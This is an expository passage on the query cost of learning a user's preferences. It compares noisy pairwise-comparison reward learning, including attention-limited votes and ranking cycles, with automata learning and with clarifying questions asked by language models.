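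Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. The number of choices needed depends on how noisy they are, and automata theory mostly ignores such noise. According to *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025), learning the relative importance of *d* features to within an error of ε takes at least on the order of *d*/ε² comparisons, so halving the error quadruples the minimum. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) derives a guarantee that depends on how much the compared options differ in value (the margin) and how well the comparisons connect all the options. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) examines how the method of selecting answers for comparison affects both the margin and this connectivity.

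Choosing which options to compare also helps reduce the number of questions. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) contrasts picking pairs at random with picking them as a sorting algorithm would. With 100 options, it takes about 45,000 random draws on average to see every pair at least once, while sorting takes fewer than 600 comparisons if the answers are consistent.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds that a vote can be close because the options are about equally good or because people fail to notice what makes one much better. In Xing's model, the strength of a person's choice is the real difference in value, δ, multiplied by their attention to it, β. Finding out which option is better takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) answers, so halving the attention quadruples the number needed. Choosing which pairs to compare more cleverly doesn't make up for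 attention that stays low.

Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose people choose the best of three options 60 per cent of the time against either of the others. They choose the second best over the worst 88 per cent of the time, because that difference is easier to see. The standard method, which fits one score to each option, then ranks the second best first. More votes of the same kind will not correct this. Xing also found cycles in people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models. The cycles were too strong to be chance, and no set of scores can reproduce them.

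People could easily overlook the difference when the medicine is handled once, early in a long course of action. The automata learner would then treat their wrong verdict as correct, while the reward learner would infer that the early handling hardly matters.

| Approach | Who answers | What it counts | How the number grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automata learning | One person | Verdicts on words and on whole rules | About *kn*² in the worst case |
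| Brown and colleagues | The robot | Questions that test it against known values | Two, in the most idealised setting |
| Nayebi | Everybody involved | Bits exchanged | At least *MN*² log(1/ε) |
| Xing | People comparing options | Answers needed to find the better of two | 1/(β²δ²) |

### Which conclusions carry over

The need for a source of counterexamples is well supported because it also appears in a different model, which makes it less likely to be an accident of automata theory. A learner that asks only about single cases can't tell when it has finished unless it knows a limit on the size of the rule or on how much lookahead it needs.

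No efficient learner can rely on counterexamples alone either, if the user may choose unhelpful ones. Koriche and Zanuttini prove this for preference networks, using the technique Angluin used for automata. An assistant therefore needs both a way to discover its mistakes and a way to ask about them.

The keypad code and the grid of 400 items are different problems, but in both, almost every question gets the answer "no" until the learner finds the right combination. Any preference with this structure will also take many questions to find by trial, whatever formalism represents it.

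The exact formulas depend much more on the model. The term *kn*² comes from automata in which any event may lead from any state to any other, and people's rules are probably more orderly. The term *n* log *m* comes from the way particular algorithms process counterexamples. The formulas also assume a teacher who always gives the least useful answer, which helps in proving guarantees but describes few users. Multiplying such a formula by half a minute per question would therefore not reliably predict how long an assistant must question its user.

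### Clarifying questions from language models

Assistants based on language models can ask about a whole category of cases at once. For example, the question "If somebody touches the medicine first, does it help to wash afterwards and start again?" covers infinitely many words, and a correct answer separates the strict rule from the lenient one. The lower bounds on membership queries don't apply to such questions. In the keypad example, a learner that can ask questions such as whether the first digit is above 2 needs at most three answers for each of the eight digits, or 24 in total, instead of 390,625.

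The counting argument still applies, because a yes-or-no answer can't provide more than one bit. Someone who knows only that a rule has four states and three events needs 25 such answers in the worst case. A language model can do better on average because it has information about which rules are common. Suppose it assigns a probability of one half to the strict rule and one quarter to the lenient rule, and spreads the remaining quarter evenly over the 26.6 million four-state rules. With ideal questions, it would need fewer than eight answers on average. A person with an unusual rule would have to answer up to 27 questions, two more than the worst case without these probabilities.

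The model may stop asking questions too early for such a person. Unlike L*, it has no table that must be closed and consistent before it proposes a rule, so it may propose one after a few sensible answers. General questions are also easier to misunderstand than single cases, since "wash before you handle the medicine" can mean either rule.

The two methods could compensate for each other's weaknesses. The language model would ask general questions to rule out most candidates, and an automata learner would then look for short words on which the remaining candidates disagree. If it found `mwm`, the assistant could describe the case and point out that the first handling came before any wash. In Xing's terms, this would raise the person's attention to the relevant difference, which repeating the question would not do.
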